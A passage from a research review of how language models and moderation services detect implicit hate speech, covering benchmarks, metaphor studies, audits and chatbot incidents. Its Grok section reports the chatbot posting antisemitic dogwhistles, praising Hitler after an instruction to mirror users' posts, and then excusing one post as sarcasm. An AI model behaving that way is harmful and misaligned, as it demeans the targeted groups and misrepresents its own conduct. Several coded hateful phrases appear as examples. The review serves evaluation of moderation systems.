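Qwen3Guard-4B is the exception to the general decline, flagging more texts with a coded group name than openly hostile posts. Su and colleagues conclude that it is more sensitive to coded references, but it may instead be reacting to the odd phrasing that such references produce. Testing it on harmless sentences containing the same phrases would show which explanation is right, but the main test includes none.

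GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model that reasons before answering, flagged 48.9% of the plain arguments and 10.7% of the veiled posts. The much smaller Gemma3-4B flagged far more of both. General reasoning ability was evidently not enough to catch soft hate, though Gemma may flag more text of every kind.

### Texts that stopped being hateful

The annotators rejected 36% of the veiled posts because they could not infer a hostile view. In 32% they could not tell which group the post was about. A detector that always agreed with the annotators would therefore score about 64 on the veiled posts, so GPT-5-mini's 49.8 is much closer to the highest attainable score than it looks.

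How near depends on which posts it flagged. If GPT-5-mini flagged only posts that the annotators would accept, it caught

49.8 / 64.0 = 78%

of them. If it also flagged every post they would reject, it caught only

(49.8 − 36.0) / 64.0 = 22%

The truth is probably closer to the first figure, since a capable model has more reason to flag the clearer posts.

The same correction affects the averages. If the twelve systems flagged none of the rejected texts, they caught about 51% of the accepted arguments. Fewer of the veiled posts were accepted, so at that rate the systems would have flagged 33% of all veiled posts, but they flagged 21.2%. On this assumption, roughly half of the fall from 43.5% to 21.2% comes from texts that had lost their hostile meaning, and the rest comes from the detectors catching a smaller share of the accepted posts.

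The starting figure of 76.8 is also too high. Su and colleagues kept a hostile post only if more than seven of eleven detectors flagged it, and about half of the systems they later tested were among those eleven. Under this rule, the eleven detectors must have flagged, on average, at least 8/11 (73%) of the hostile posts. Ordinary hostile posts would include many that those detectors miss. Su and colleagues selected the softer texts in the opposite way, removing those that two other hate classifiers recognised. Both choices widen the gap between the hostile posts and the softer versions, so the drop of 33 points to the plain arguments is probably larger than wording alone would cause. The choice of hostile posts can't explain the further decline from one softer version to the next.

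Su and colleagues checked whether the texts resemble real soft hate. They mixed 155 of them with 155 posts from the social network X and asked annotators to tell them apart. The annotators were right 57.1% of the time, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The style is therefore fairly realistic, though the test didn't measure how common such posts are.

### What the harmless texts add

The main scores count only hateful texts, so a program that flagged everything would score 100. Real classifiers can come close to flagging everything. When Zhao and colleagues trained a BERT classifier on explicit hate and tested it on implicit hate from the AbuseEval collection, its recall was 1.00 and its precision was 0.14.

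Su and colleagues partly addressed this concern with an additional experiment on harmless texts. They reversed 500 of the hostile conclusions, so that, for example, a claim that a group should be restricted became a claim that it should be welcomed. They then created a matching text for each reversed conclusion and gave three models a mixture of hateful and harmless texts.

If half the texts in such a mixture are harmless, r is the share of hateful texts that a model flags and s is the share of harmless texts that it passes, then

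accuracy = (r + s) / 2

so s is twice the accuracy minus r. The last column of the table uses this formula, with each model's result on the veiled posts as r.

| Model | Accuracy | Macro F1 | Veiled posts flagged | Harmless texts passed (calculated) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5-mini | 72.6 | 71.1 | 49.8 | 95.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 62.3 | 56.0 | 24.6 | 100.0 |
| GPT-OSS | 55.1 | 44.1 | 10.7 | 99.5 |

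The macro F1 scores support the calculation. The values of r and s in the table reproduce all three published scores to within a tenth of a point, which would be unlikely if the mixture had been different.

These three models therefore raised few false alarms, about 5% for GPT-5-mini and almost none for the other two. Their accuracy was low because they missed hate. GPT-OSS called nearly every text harmless, and its accuracy of 55.1% is barely better than it would get by always doing so. GPT-5-mini's 72.6% is better than it seems, since annotators agreed with the intended labels only 85.7% of the time on a balanced sample of hateful and harmless texts.

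However, the harmless texts were probably easy to classify correctly. An argument for welcoming Velans is friendly to them, so a detector could classify it as harmless based on its tone. A criminologist's report on Velan arrest rates, or a news story about a river festival, would be a harder test. There are also no comparable figures for Gemma3-4B or the guard models, so Gemma's high scores may come with many more false alarms than GPT-5-mini's.

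### Small models and narrow policies

The three guard models had between one and four billion parameters. Larger versions of all three existed, and larger general models had sometimes caught more hate without profanity than smaller ones. The results for LlamaGuard3-1B are a reason to distrust that model as a filter for soft hate, but they are not a reliable estimate of how its 8-billion-parameter version would perform. All twelve systems date from 2025 or earlier, so newer models may well do better.

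Policies also affect the results, because a guard model with a narrow policy might interpret "Velans raise crime" correctly and still label it safe. The general models had a broader instruction, but it covered only what the text contained and did not mention implied conclusions. The experiment measures how the systems behave under these instructions, so it can't separate a failure to interpret the text from faithful use of a policy that doesn't cover soft hate.

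Differences between target groups are also hard to interpret. GPT-5-mini flagged 84.7% of the plain arguments about gay and lesbian people and 78.3% of those about women, but only 20.0% of those about "the elite". Su and colleagues see a possible bias in how models treat social class. But the low rate may be correct, because many hate speech policies don't protect elites, and arguing that rich people have too much influence is ordinary politics. The percentages also suggest that the test included only about 30 plain arguments about the elite.

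Other differences are harder to justify. Qwen3Guard-4B flagged 39.0% of the arguments about gay and lesbian people, 14.3% of those about women and 5.1% of those about the working class. A provider that relied on this model would protect some groups from soft hate much better than others.

### Supplying the hidden premise

Su and colleagues then asked why models miss soft hate. A model might not recognise hostility towards a group, or it might recognise hostility but fail to work out what the text implies. To distinguish these explanations, they gave three small general models the softer texts again, first with the unstated premise added and then with the unstated rule added too. For the argument about Velans and crime, the premise might be "Velans harm our community", and the rule "If something causes harm, the town should control it."

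Qwen3-4B flagged 23.0% of the veiled posts when they were presented alone, 92.4% when the premise was added, and 94.2% with both the premise and the rule. The other two models, Gemma3-4B and Llama3.2-3B, also improved on all three softer versions.

Su and colleagues conclude that models fail mainly because they do not make the inference, and that moderation systems need to reconstruct such arguments. Their experiment does rule out one explanation, that Qwen3-4B failed on the veiled posts because it is generally reluctant to flag hostility without slurs. The model readily called a text hateful when the hostile claim was stated explicitly.

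The premise "Velans harm our community" is a problem because it names and condemns a target that a veiled post leaves unnamed. Adding it turns soft hate into something close to the hostile original, and Qwen3-4B then flagged 92.4% of the posts, compared with 93.5% of the hostile ones. The model may have responded to the premise alone. If so, the experiment only confirms that a model can recognise explicit hate.

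Two further conditions would help decide between these explanations. The first gives the model only the premise. If the model flags 92% of the premises without the posts, the posts contributed nothing. The second attaches a hostile premise to a harmless post that doesn't imply it. A model that follows the argument should detect that the premise doesn't fit, whereas one that judges only the premise will flag the post anyway.

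Even then, a model in an output filter would have to write the premise itself and might invent one. The result for GPT-OSS-20B is discouraging, because the model could reason about each veiled post but flagged only one in ten. It wasn't told to look for a hidden premise, though, so the result doesn't settle whether that instruction would help.

The rule added little once the premise was there, less than two percentage points for Qwen3-4B on the veiled posts. For an operator who wants a model to supply the missing steps, this suggests asking first for the claim about the group rather than for the whole argument.

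### Training a classifier to ignore style

If wording misleads a classifier, its developers can try to train it to ignore wording. Zhao and colleagues did this with CADET, a classifier built on the encoder RoBERTa. CADET splits the vector for each post into parts for motive, target, style and context, and predicts hate from the motive part. Training switches the style part between explicit and implicit, and penalises the classifier if its prediction changes. Because the switch happens inside the vector, nobody has to write new hateful text for the training.

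The test used the 375 reworded tweets that had passed the human check. Every classifier had been trained only on explicit hate.

| Classifier | Macro F1 |
|---|---:|
| HateXplain | 0.55 |
| HateBERT | 0.56 |
| PEACE | 0.63 |
| HateWATCH | 0.68 |
| CADET | 0.76 |

The ranking supports the general idea of separating causes from superficial clues, since PEACE and HateWATCH are earlier methods that also try to do this. Before scoring the classifiers, the researchers removed rewordings that changed the meaning, which makes the test fairer than SoftHateBench in that respect.

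The test is small, however, and GPT-4 wrote all the rewordings, so the softened tweets probably share habits that human writers don't have. The researchers call the part of the vector that CADET uses "motivation" because they hope that is what it contains, but the classifier learns it from the text and the labels, with no access to what any writer wanted. A better score on reworded tweets shows that the method copes with some changes of style, but it could still fail on "our friends from the river", which takes local knowledge to understand.

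### Metaphor with and without hate

SoftHateBench doesn't rewrite hostile posts as metaphors. In *Sheep's Skin, Wolf's Deeds*, Zeng, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4o and guard models of the time, including ShieldGemma and Llama Guard, often classified metaphorical hate as harmless. A model could make this mistake because it misinterprets the metaphor, or because it interprets the metaphor correctly but doesn't classify its meaning as hateful. Tests that use metaphors without hate provide evidence about the first explanation.

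*Large Language Model Displays Emergent Ability to Interpret Novel Literary Metaphors* (Ichien, Stamenković and Holyoak, 2023) describes an early test of this kind. GPT-4 was given 1,146 metaphors from the Fig-QA collection and had to choose between two literal readings of each. For instance, it had to decide whether clothing that "has the smell of a crowded gym" smells pleasant or awful. GPT-4 chose correctly 91.27% of the time, compared with 94.42% for people and 68.41% for GPT-3. On 3.35% of the questions it replied that neither reading was right, which counted as an error. Without those questions its score would have been 94.4%, the same as people's.

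Fig-QA's metaphors are easy, so Ichien and colleagues also used 55 metaphors from Serbian poetry, translated into English. GPT-4 and 39 American students explained lines such as "A cemetery is a sad theatre". Three judges who did not know that any of the explanations were machine-written rated GPT-4's higher than the students'. The researchers found 19 of the 55 translated phrases already online, but GPT-4 could not fill in missing lines from the original poems, so memory is unlikely to explain most of its success.

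This is strong evidence that language models can interpret metaphors. But the task was easier than moderation in an important way, because Ichien and colleagues asked GPT-4 to interpret an expression, which signals that there is something to interpret. An output filter gets no such signal that "the garden needs weeding" may not be about a garden.

Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri (2025), in *Metaphor and Large Language Models*, are more sceptical. They gave seven models pairs of sentences from five collections and asked whether the second sentence followed from the first. Each pair contained a metaphor. They then had another language model replace the metaphorical sentences with literal paraphrases to see whether metaphor made the task harder.

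Metaphor seemed to make the task easier. The best model, Qwen2.5-72B, averaged 92.1% on the original pairs and 85.9% on the literal ones. Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri attribute this to the similarity of the sentences in each pair, which they measured by Levenshtein distance, the number of characters one must insert, delete or replace to turn one sentence into the other. In most of these collections, the second sentence was made by replacing a word or two in the first, so the original pairs had many words in common, and paraphrasing removed that overlap.

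| Collection | Accuracy, metaphor | Accuracy, literal | Distance, metaphor | Distance, literal |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Figurative-NLI | 95.43 | 88.58 | 6.07 | 24.22 |
| IMPLI | 95.04 | 87.57 | 12.37 | 35.21 |
| Meta4XNLI | 90.47 | 88.63 | 101.44 | 108.42 |
| FLUTE | 87.50 | 86.69 | 23.60 | 37.20 |
| Fig-QA | 85.24 | 80.57 | 27.31 | 36.32 |

Models are most accurate on the two collections with the most similar sentences, and their accuracy on these collections also drops the most after paraphrasing. Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri conclude from this that superficial features influence the models more than metaphor does. If they are right, high scores on these collections are poor evidence that a model would understand the weeding remark, which has no similar sentence to compare it with.

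But Meta4XNLI, the only one of the five collections not built mainly by replacing words, is a large exception in their table. Its sentences are by far the least similar, yet Qwen2.5-72B did better on them than on FLUTE or Fig-QA. The distance is also a crude measure for comparing collections, because it grows with sentence length and Meta4XNLI's sentences are about twice as long as the others.

Some of the paraphrases were faulty. One changed the statement that a woman was a fashion house's "muse" to say that she worked for it as a model. The new wording doesn't imply that she was a muse, so the language model was right to change its answer but lost a point for it. Other paraphrases introduced new metaphors. Sanchez-Bayona and Agerri report these errors and recommend having people write the paraphrases. Until someone repeats the test that way, superficial similarity and bad paraphrases are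 both plausible explanations for part of the result.

More recent work suggests that models represent metaphor as more than word similarity. In *Learning the Cue or Learning the Word*, Kurtyigit, Schulte im Walde and Fraser (2026) trained RoBERTa to recognise metaphorical verbs after removing every example of certain verbs from the training set. The model did best on verbs it had seen but still did well on those it had not. They conclude that it learned mainly from patterns in the context. This is encouraging for hate detection, because many hate classifiers use the same encoder and no training set will contain every verb that can demean a group.

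Li, Andersen and Lewis (2026), in *The Geometry of Metaphor*, looked inside language models with between 7 and 72 billion parameters. They compared the models' internal vectors for sentences such as "The welcome is warm" and for literal sentences of the same form, and found that the two kinds lay largely on different sides of a boundary. They then moved a vector h across it by adding the difference between the two averages:

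h ← h + α(μ_metaphorical − μ_literal)

When a model had wrongly labelled a sentence as literal or metaphorical, shifting its vectors towards the correct side fixed 54% to 88% of the mistakes, depending on the model. The researchers had to know the right answer to choose the direction, so this is not a way to build a better detector, but it does show that the models use the difference between literal and metaphorical language when they answer. A stronger shift changed one model's description of an "icy pavement" from "extremely cold and slippery" to "extremely cold and unfriendly".

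The same models were less reliable at interpreting metaphors. When judging whether a paraphrase fitted, they were right between 70% and 86% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. Li and colleagues used only short English sentences with a fixed structure, and the models date from 2024 or earlier.

A detector must also judge whether a metaphor it recognises is hateful. A test could use four versions of the weeding remark: the remark itself in an argument about immigration, a plain demand to expel the Velans in the same argument, the remark made by a landlady with a neglected flower bed, and a plain complaint about that flower bed. The difference in detection rates between the first two would measure how much the metaphor reduces detection, and the last two would show whether a detector that catches the metaphor also flags harmless remarks about gardening.

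## Observations of chatbots and moderation services in public use

Researchers choose the texts and instructions in a controlled test, but in public use a provider can change a chatbot's instructions overnight, and strangers' posts can become part of its input. Both factors contributed to the best-known failure so far, which involved Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X.

### Grok in July 2025

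On 8 July 2025, Grok identified a person in a screenshot as Cindy Steinberg. According to PolitiFact, a troll account under that name had called children who died in Texas floods "future fascists". CBS News reports that Grok described this as "hate dressed as activism" and added, "and that surname? Every damn time, as they say."

The remark contains no slur and makes no statement about Jews. PolitiFact explains that "every damn time" refers to an antisemitic meme that people use in response to Jewish surnames. Readers who don't know the meme can still suspect something, because the only reason to mention a surname is to explain the behaviour. The hidden meaning is therefore easier to notice than in "our friends from the river", which sounds like ordinary news to an outsider.

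When users asked about the surname, Grok explained the phrase as a nod to a "pattern-noticing meme" about people with surnames that are "often Jewish". People who use dogwhistles normally avoid explaining them. In another post, Grok wrote that Hitler would "spot the pattern and handle it decisively". According to Engadget's *Grok sure seems antisemitic after its recent update*, it later defended that post as "a sarcastic jab at a troll", the kind of excuse that irony usually allows.

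The two-word list used earlier, "hate" and "vermin", would have flagged the surname remark only because Grok happened to use "hate" to condemn someone else. Without that clause, a list of slurs would have matched nothing. A profanity list might have matched "damn", but it would also have flagged harmless complaints containing the word. Listing the surname would have blocked harmless mentions of everyone who has it. Listing "Hitler" would have caught some of the worst posts but also blocked answers about the Second World War.

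Reuters' *Antisemitic Posts on X by Grok Chatbot Raise Questions about Musk's xAI* (2025) reports that Grok's antisemitic posts on X came down after complaints from users and the Anti-Defamation League, a US organisation that fights antisemitism. According to Fox Business' *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, goes on antisemitic tirade*, xAI said that it had acted "to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X". The statement describes an output filter but does not indicate whether it would recognise an antisemitic remark about a surname.

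xAI later apologised and gave a cause. In the statement quoted in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025), it blamed an update to code "upstream of the @grok bot", which was active for 16 hours and made Grok "susceptible to existing X user posts", including extremist ones. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* adds that an outdated instruction in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a chatbot receives with every conversation, had led Grok to mirror the tone and context of posts. The instructions included "You tell it like it is", according to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content*. xAI removed the old code and restructured the system. It also suspended Grok's posting and promised to publish the new system prompt, according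 to the news agency JNS.

This explanation fits the experiment by Liu and colleagues, in which models produced more harmful answers when the request favoured the subject of a coded term. But only xAI could examine the code. Its claim that the fault was "independent of the underlying language model" offers limited reassurance, because the model followed the instruction to copy its surroundings even when this meant praising Hitler, and another model might have refused. Testing this would require running several models with the old instructions and the same posts.

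The episode also shows a limit of laboratory tests. A provider could have tested Grok's language model thoroughly in June and learned nothing about an instruction that took effect in July. The failure rate is unknown because nobody has published how many of Grok's answers during those 16 hours were harmless. The episode became news largely because some posts were openly pro-Nazi. If Grok had posted only the remark about the surname, far fewer people might have complained.

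### An audit of five moderation services

Audits can measure failures that nobody would report. For *Lost in Moderation* (2025), the largest audit of commercial moderation services described here, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues sent more than five million queries to services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and to Perspective, from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. The queries came from about 105,000 English texts in four research collections. Many were altered copies of the same text, which the researchers used to find which words affected a score.

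The table gives the percentage of hateful texts that each service missed and the percentage of harmless texts that it wrongly flagged. ToxiGen and SBIC contain a lot of implicit hate, while Civil Comments consists of longer comments in which the hate is mostly explicit.

| Service | ToxiGen: missed | ToxiGen: false alarms | SBIC: missed | SBIC: false alarms | Civil Comments: missed | Civil Comments: false alarms |
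|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Amazon | 51.9 | 7.2 | 25.1 | 12.9 | 8.1 | 7.5 |
| Google | 35.5 | 39.1 | 22.4 | 50.3 | 1.8 | 58.4 |
| OpenAI | 33.2 | 5.6 | 53.4 | 9.0 | 25.6 | 17.1 |
| Microsoft | 63.9 | 16.4 | 42.0 | 32.0 | 28.1 | 20.4 |
| Perspective | 75.4 | 1.2 | 55.0 | 21.8 | 20.9 | 3.3 |

Every service missed a larger share of the hate in ToxiGen and SBIC than in Civil Comments. Google's service missed relatively little because it flagged so many texts. It flagged 385 of 400 ToxiGen texts about Jewish people, although half of the 400 were harmless.

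One figure in the table is probably wrong. In a collection with equal numbers of hateful and harmless texts,

accuracy = 1 − (miss rate + false-alarm rate) / 2

If OpenAI's service missed 33.2% of the hateful texts in ToxiGen, its accuracy would be 80.6%, but the published accuracy is 70.3%. That accuracy and the published F1 score both imply that the service missed about 54%, which would be about as much as Amazon's service missed. The other services' ToxiGen figures are consistent.

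Perspective's miss rate of 75.4% depends heavily on the threshold. Its area under the ROC curve was 0.829, so it usually gave a hateful text a higher score than a harmless one, even though most hateful texts scored too low to be flagged. If both sets of scores followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold that flagged 10% of harmless texts would catch roughly half of the hateful ones instead of a quarter. Microsoft's service had an area of only 0.670, so a different threshold would help it less. Hartmann and colleagues recommend that providers give customers better guidance on thresholds.

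### Which groups and phrasings the services got wrong

To measure how much a group's name affects the score, Hartmann and colleagues replaced the names of minorities with those of dominant groups and left the rest of each sentence unchanged. The word "gay" raised scores by 0.24 on average, compared with 0.05 for the broader label "LGBTQ+". A harmless sentence that would otherwise score 0.3 could therefore cross a threshold of 0.5 because it contains the word "gay". Similarly, in the laboratory test on HateBench's generated texts, "gay" had the most influence on three detectors.

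For some groups, the services instead erred by scoring text too low. The same sentence mostly scored lower with a word for Latino people than with the word "white", and the services often missed hate against Asian and disabled people. They were most accurate on texts about women. Results for Muslims varied widely. On ToxiGen, Google's service ranked texts from a Muslim-focused sample no better than chance, with an area under the curve of 0.50, while OpenAI's and Perspective reached 0.85 and 0.86. Amazon's service tended to give harmless sentences higher scores when they mentioned Muslims or Jews. The audit covered eight groups, which did not include migrants.

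The researchers also examined 2,014 errors, using estimates of how much each word contributed to the score. In the missed texts, words such as "lucky", "health" and "brave" pushed scores towards harmless. A service that treats pleasant words this way would probably pass the chatbot's remark about "warm and loyal" Velans. For each service, between 8% and 15% of the missed texts referred to the group indirectly or by an unfamiliar name. False alarms included neutral descriptions of minorities, reclaimed slurs, and posts that argued against hate.

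The true miss rates are probably somewhat lower than those in the table, because the researchers considered 7–12% of the missed texts, depending on the service, not hateful and were unsure about, or could not explain, another 12–18%. The tests date from March to August 2024, and the services may have changed since. Still, the audit casts doubt on the good scores that detectors achieved on HateBench. Perspective caught 87% of the hateful texts there but only about 25% in ToxiGen and 45% in SBIC. The HateBench texts, which were generated by blunt requests for abuse, were evidently easier to detect.

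### The closure of Perspective

Perspective will be unavailable for further audits after 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Jigsaw is closing the service because AI has advanced and demand for a separate tool of this kind has fallen, it says. It offers no direct help with migration and recommends no particular successor, mentioning only "various tools" inspired by Perspective.

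Some users get more specific advice from the companies that built Perspective into their products. On the support forum of Discourse, which makes software for online communities, the suggested replacement is a language model combined with an automation tool. One forum owner complained that Google's Gemini Flash 2.0 was not good enough for their community, and another participant advised trying a newer version.

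The laboratory results suggest that replacing Perspective with a general language model will change which moderation mistakes a forum makes. In Ye and colleagues' tests, general language models caught far more of the hate that contained no profanity than Perspective did, but they also wrongly flagged more harmless swearing. A community where friendly swearing is common may notice the extra false alarms before it notices that the new system catches more implicit hate. An operator should run both systems on the same posts before the end of December, while that is still possible.

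Researchers will also lose a common measuring tool. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau et al., 2026) treats Perspective's closure as a lesson about the infrastructure that such measurement depends on. Once the service is gone, nobody can use it to rescore the continuations that Surana and colleagues measured, or check whether a changed result comes from the model or the scorer. Published texts and labels will remain usable, but nobody will know how Perspective would have scored new texts.

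### The same questions in Persian and English

Advocacy groups have tested chatbots with questions that an ordinary user might ask. ADL's *Lost in Translation* (2026) tested GPT-5, Gemini 3 Fast, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.1 with eight questions about antisemitism and the war in Iran. Each model was asked every question ten times in English and ten times in Persian between 9 and 30 March 2026. That design gives 640 answers, although ADL reports 800.

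One question was whether recent US behaviour towards Iran had been "Jewlike". The word corresponds to a Persian adjective for negative traits that speakers attribute to Jews. Gemini consistently called the term antisemitic in English, but in Persian it usually discussed national interests and military strategy instead. Such answers contain nothing hostile, so an output filter would have no reason to stop them. But they don't challenge the question's assumption that there is a Jewish way of behaving badly.

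Grok's answers differed in a similar way on whether Donald Trump was a "puppet for the Jews" in the war. In English, it rejected the idea as a conspiracy theory. In Persian, it said that Trump was not a puppet "in the strictest sense". The Persian answers were weaker, but ADL's examples show that some of them included warnings that the phrase was offensive or had antisemitic undertones.

ADL concludes that all four chatbots were worse at rejecting antisemitism in Persian. The examples make this plausible, but ADL describes most of the differences with words such as "rarely" and "nearly every" instead of counts. It translated the Persian answers by machine, and a native speaker checked only 20 of them. Translation could easily blur the difference between a firm denial and a hedged one. Repeating each question ten times shows how stable the answers are, but ADL asked only eight questions and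 deliberately wrote some of them with derogatory terms familiar in Iran.

The chatbots may also have searched the web less often in Persian, which could explain part of the gap. ADL found nearly 300 links in ChatGPT's English answers and none in its Persian ones, and many Persian answers treated the war as hypothetical. A chatbot that found recent articles when answering in English could repeat their descriptions of a phrase as antisemitic. Rerunning the test with web search turned off would show whether the language itself makes a difference.

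Laboratory work by Le Jeune and colleagues supports ADL's broader point that a provider can't assume its English results apply to other languages. *SAFARI* often found more stereotyping in English than in African languages. This is consistent with ADL's results because a model can avoid stating a stereotype itself and still fail to object when a user states one.

ADL also ran a much larger comparison in English, holding more than 25,000 chats with six models between August and October 2025, as JNS reports. Grok came last at detecting and countering antisemitic and extremist content, according to the summary in OECD's *ADL Finds xAI's Grok Chatbot Fails to Detect and Counters Antisemitism* (2026). The chats took place after xAI had removed the code it blamed for the July posts, which is a reason to doubt that this code was Grok's only weakness. The repair may still have fixed the fault xAI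 described, since the comparison covered far more than that fault.

### AI-generated posts that stayed online

CyberWell, a non-profit that monitors antisemitism on social media, studied what happens after people publish AI-generated material. Its study, *AI-Generated Antisemitism*, covers 307 posts from January 2025 to February 2026 that CyberWell had confirmed to be both AI-generated and antisemitic. Together, the posts had more than 30 million views. Nearly four in five were on TikTok, Instagram or YouTube, so the study is mainly about video and provides little evidence of how well platforms detect AI-generated text.

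The platforms removed 63.5% of the posts overall. TikTok removed 88.2% of those it hosted, Meta 67%, YouTube 28.1% and X 20%. CyberWell warns that the overall rate is unusually high partly because the collection contains a lot of violent material, which platforms remove more readily, and relatively few posts from X. Some violent posts received hundreds of thousands of views before the platforms removed them.

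CyberWell found that the posts that stayed online were typically implicit, relying on coded language, mockery, stereotypes or labels such as "#satire". This agrees with the laboratory finding that detectors miss more hate that lacks openly hostile words. But the posts were not matched for subject or platform. If implicit posts were more common on X, they would have stayed online more often even if every platform treated implicit and explicit posts alike. And because CyberWell included only posts it considered antisemitic, its removal rates don't measure false alarms.

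### Biographies of people with Jewish names

Two Israeli researchers, Michael Gilead and Gal Gutman, looked for a stereotype that may not be visible in any single answer. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli study finds that AI regurgitates antisemitic stereotypes*, they had GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, produce 252 names of Jewish and non-Jewish Americans aged 18 to 80. That number matches one man and one woman from each category for every age:

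63 ages × 2 sexes × 2 categories = 252

The model then wrote a 100-word biography for each name. After the researchers removed references to religion, AI systems rated the characters' personalities and social traits. They rated characters with Jewish names as more competent, privileged, dominant and obsessive, but less likeable and less warm. DeepSeek-V3 and a Mistral model gave similar results.

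The bias appears only when someone compares many biographies, as with the jobs in finance that Le Jeune and colleagues found in generated stories. The two studies support each other, but Gilead and Gutman told the model to imagine itself as a novelist skilled at choosing names to suit character traits. This probably strengthened the effect by encouraging the model to treat a name as a clue to personality. A neutral request for a biography might produce a smaller difference. The AI raters may also share the stereotype they are measuring, which makes the result less certain.

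ADL's and CyberWell's studies also concern antisemitism, so none of the three shows how chatbots write about Muslims, migrants or women. The method would transfer easily to these groups. A researcher could compare chatbots' biographies of women and men with the same job, or ask chatbots in several languages about migrants.

### The Oversight Board's inquiry

In *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views*, the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, ruled that a deepfake of a local politician was hate speech against refugees and overturned Meta's decision to leave it on Facebook. One wrong decision doesn't show how often Meta makes such mistakes, but the Board may soon have access to better evidence.

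In March 2026, Meta announced that it would moderate content with more advanced AI models, which it said would catch more violations and work in 98% of the languages people speak online. In *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, Oversight Board co-chairs Aswad, Carozza and colleagues welcomed the possible benefits but noted that AI systems "still struggle with the nuances of sarcasm, humor and coded language". They asked Meta to publish its test results. By June, Meta planned to shift more of its human review work to language models by the end of the year, according to MediaPost's *Meta To Use LLMs For Majority Of Content, Ad Review* (2026).

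The Oversight Board opened an inquiry on 1 October 2026. In *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026), the Board asks for evidence on how language models compare with classifiers and human reviewers, when they should pass a case to a person, and how outsiders could audit them. In its submission, CyberWell (2026) identifies coded language, humour and disclaimers as difficult cases. One example is a juice-box emoji that stands for Jews because "juice" sounds like "Jews". The Board had not published its report by early December 2026.

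The Board has early access to Meta's new system, which outside auditors usually lack, but that access is confidential. Its report would be most useful if it included an estimate of how much implicit hate the system misses, a figure that providers rarely publish. A provider can make this estimate by having people read a random sample of the texts its filter passed. Suppose a filter passes a million answers a day, and reviewers find three demeaning ones in a sample of 10,000. The best estimate is then 300 missed answers a day. If the filter correctly stops 700 others, its recall is

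700 / (700 + 300) = 70%

Three is a small number, however, so the 95% confidence interval for recall would run from about 44% to 92%. The provider would have to read many more answers to narrow it. The estimate would also be too high if reviewers overlooked coded remarks. A reviewer who had never seen the surname meme might well have judged Grok's "every damn time" harmless.

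## Human judgement: disagreement and false alarms

A detector's measured recall depends on the human labels in the test set, and labelling mistakes distort it most when hate is rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 answers are hateful, and annotators catch all 100 but also mislabel 1% of the harmless ones as hateful, for a total of 199 answers labelled hateful. A perfect detector would flag only the 100 hateful answers, so its measured recall would be 0.50.

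People may disagree about which label is wrong for a remark like the one about weeding, so researchers report how much their annotators agreed.

### How researchers measure agreement

Raw agreement can be misleadingly high when most texts are plainly harmless. For *HateDay* (2024), three annotators per language or country labelled random samples of 20,000 tweets, and all three agreed on 93.4% of them. But hateful tweets are rare in a random sample, and the annotators would have agreed on 100% if they had labelled every tweet harmless without reading it.

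Suppose two annotators label 100 answers. Both call the same 5 hateful and the same 85 harmless, and each flags 5 more that the other passes. They agree on 90%. Since each flags 10%, they would agree on 0.1² + 0.9² = 82% if they flagged answers at random. Fleiss' kappa measures how much of the remaining distance to perfect agreement they covered:

κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

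Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. It is 0.45 here because it includes a small adjustment for sample size. It also works with missing labels, and on a five-point scale it can count a disagreement between 1 and 5 more heavily than one between 1 and 2. Both measures are 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance.

Kappa values around 0.5 are common. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.50 for sorting tweets into hateful, offensive and neutral. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) reports that 42.6% of disagreements in HateXplain, another collection with three labels, were between "hateful" and "offensive". That is more than the third expected if disagreements were spread evenly over the three possible pairs of labels, but most disagreements involved the other two pairs.

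For *ParsHate* (2026), a collection of Persian tweets, annotator agreement was 0.69 on whether a tweet was hateful and 0.51 on whether the hate was implicit. Two annotators can agree that a tweet demeans someone and still differ on whether it does so openly, so the lower figure doesn't mean that they overlooked implicit hate.

### What to ask annotators

Clearer definitions often fail to resolve disagreement between annotators. *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection* (2026) cites research from 2017 in which giving annotators a definition of hate speech did not improve their agreement. It also cites work by Parmar and colleagues in which more detailed guidelines changed the labels without necessarily helping. Legal definitions have not solved the problem either. For *Hate Speech According to the Law* (2024), annotators studied three countries' laws and then judged which tweets a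 court could punish as hate speech. Average agreement was 0.42 under Italian law and 0.43 under UK law.

High agreement among annotators doesn't show that their definition is the right one. Annotators for *Explain the Flag* (2026) agreed more on French tweets (alpha 0.74) than on English ones (0.54). But their French labels matched the tweets' original labels especially poorly, apparently because the original annotators had used a narrower definition.

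Language models may be less sensitive to the choice of definition. In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026), GPT-5.4 labelled 392 conversations under six definitions. For hate speech, the labels differed on only 3 to 20 conversations per thousand. They differed more for harassment, which is relevant to remarks that humiliate one person. However, the conversations came from a test set with no category for hate speech, so few may have been difficult cases.

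Assimakopoulos, Vella Muskat and colleagues (2020), in *Annotating for Hate Speech*, argue against asking annotators "Is this hate speech?" They had analysed comments on Maltese news sites for an earlier project and were designing questions for the annotators of a larger collection, MaNeCo. In their view, discrimination runs along a continuum from unintended offence to calls for violence, and each annotator places the threshold for hate speech at a different point, so people who understand a comment the same way may label it differently.

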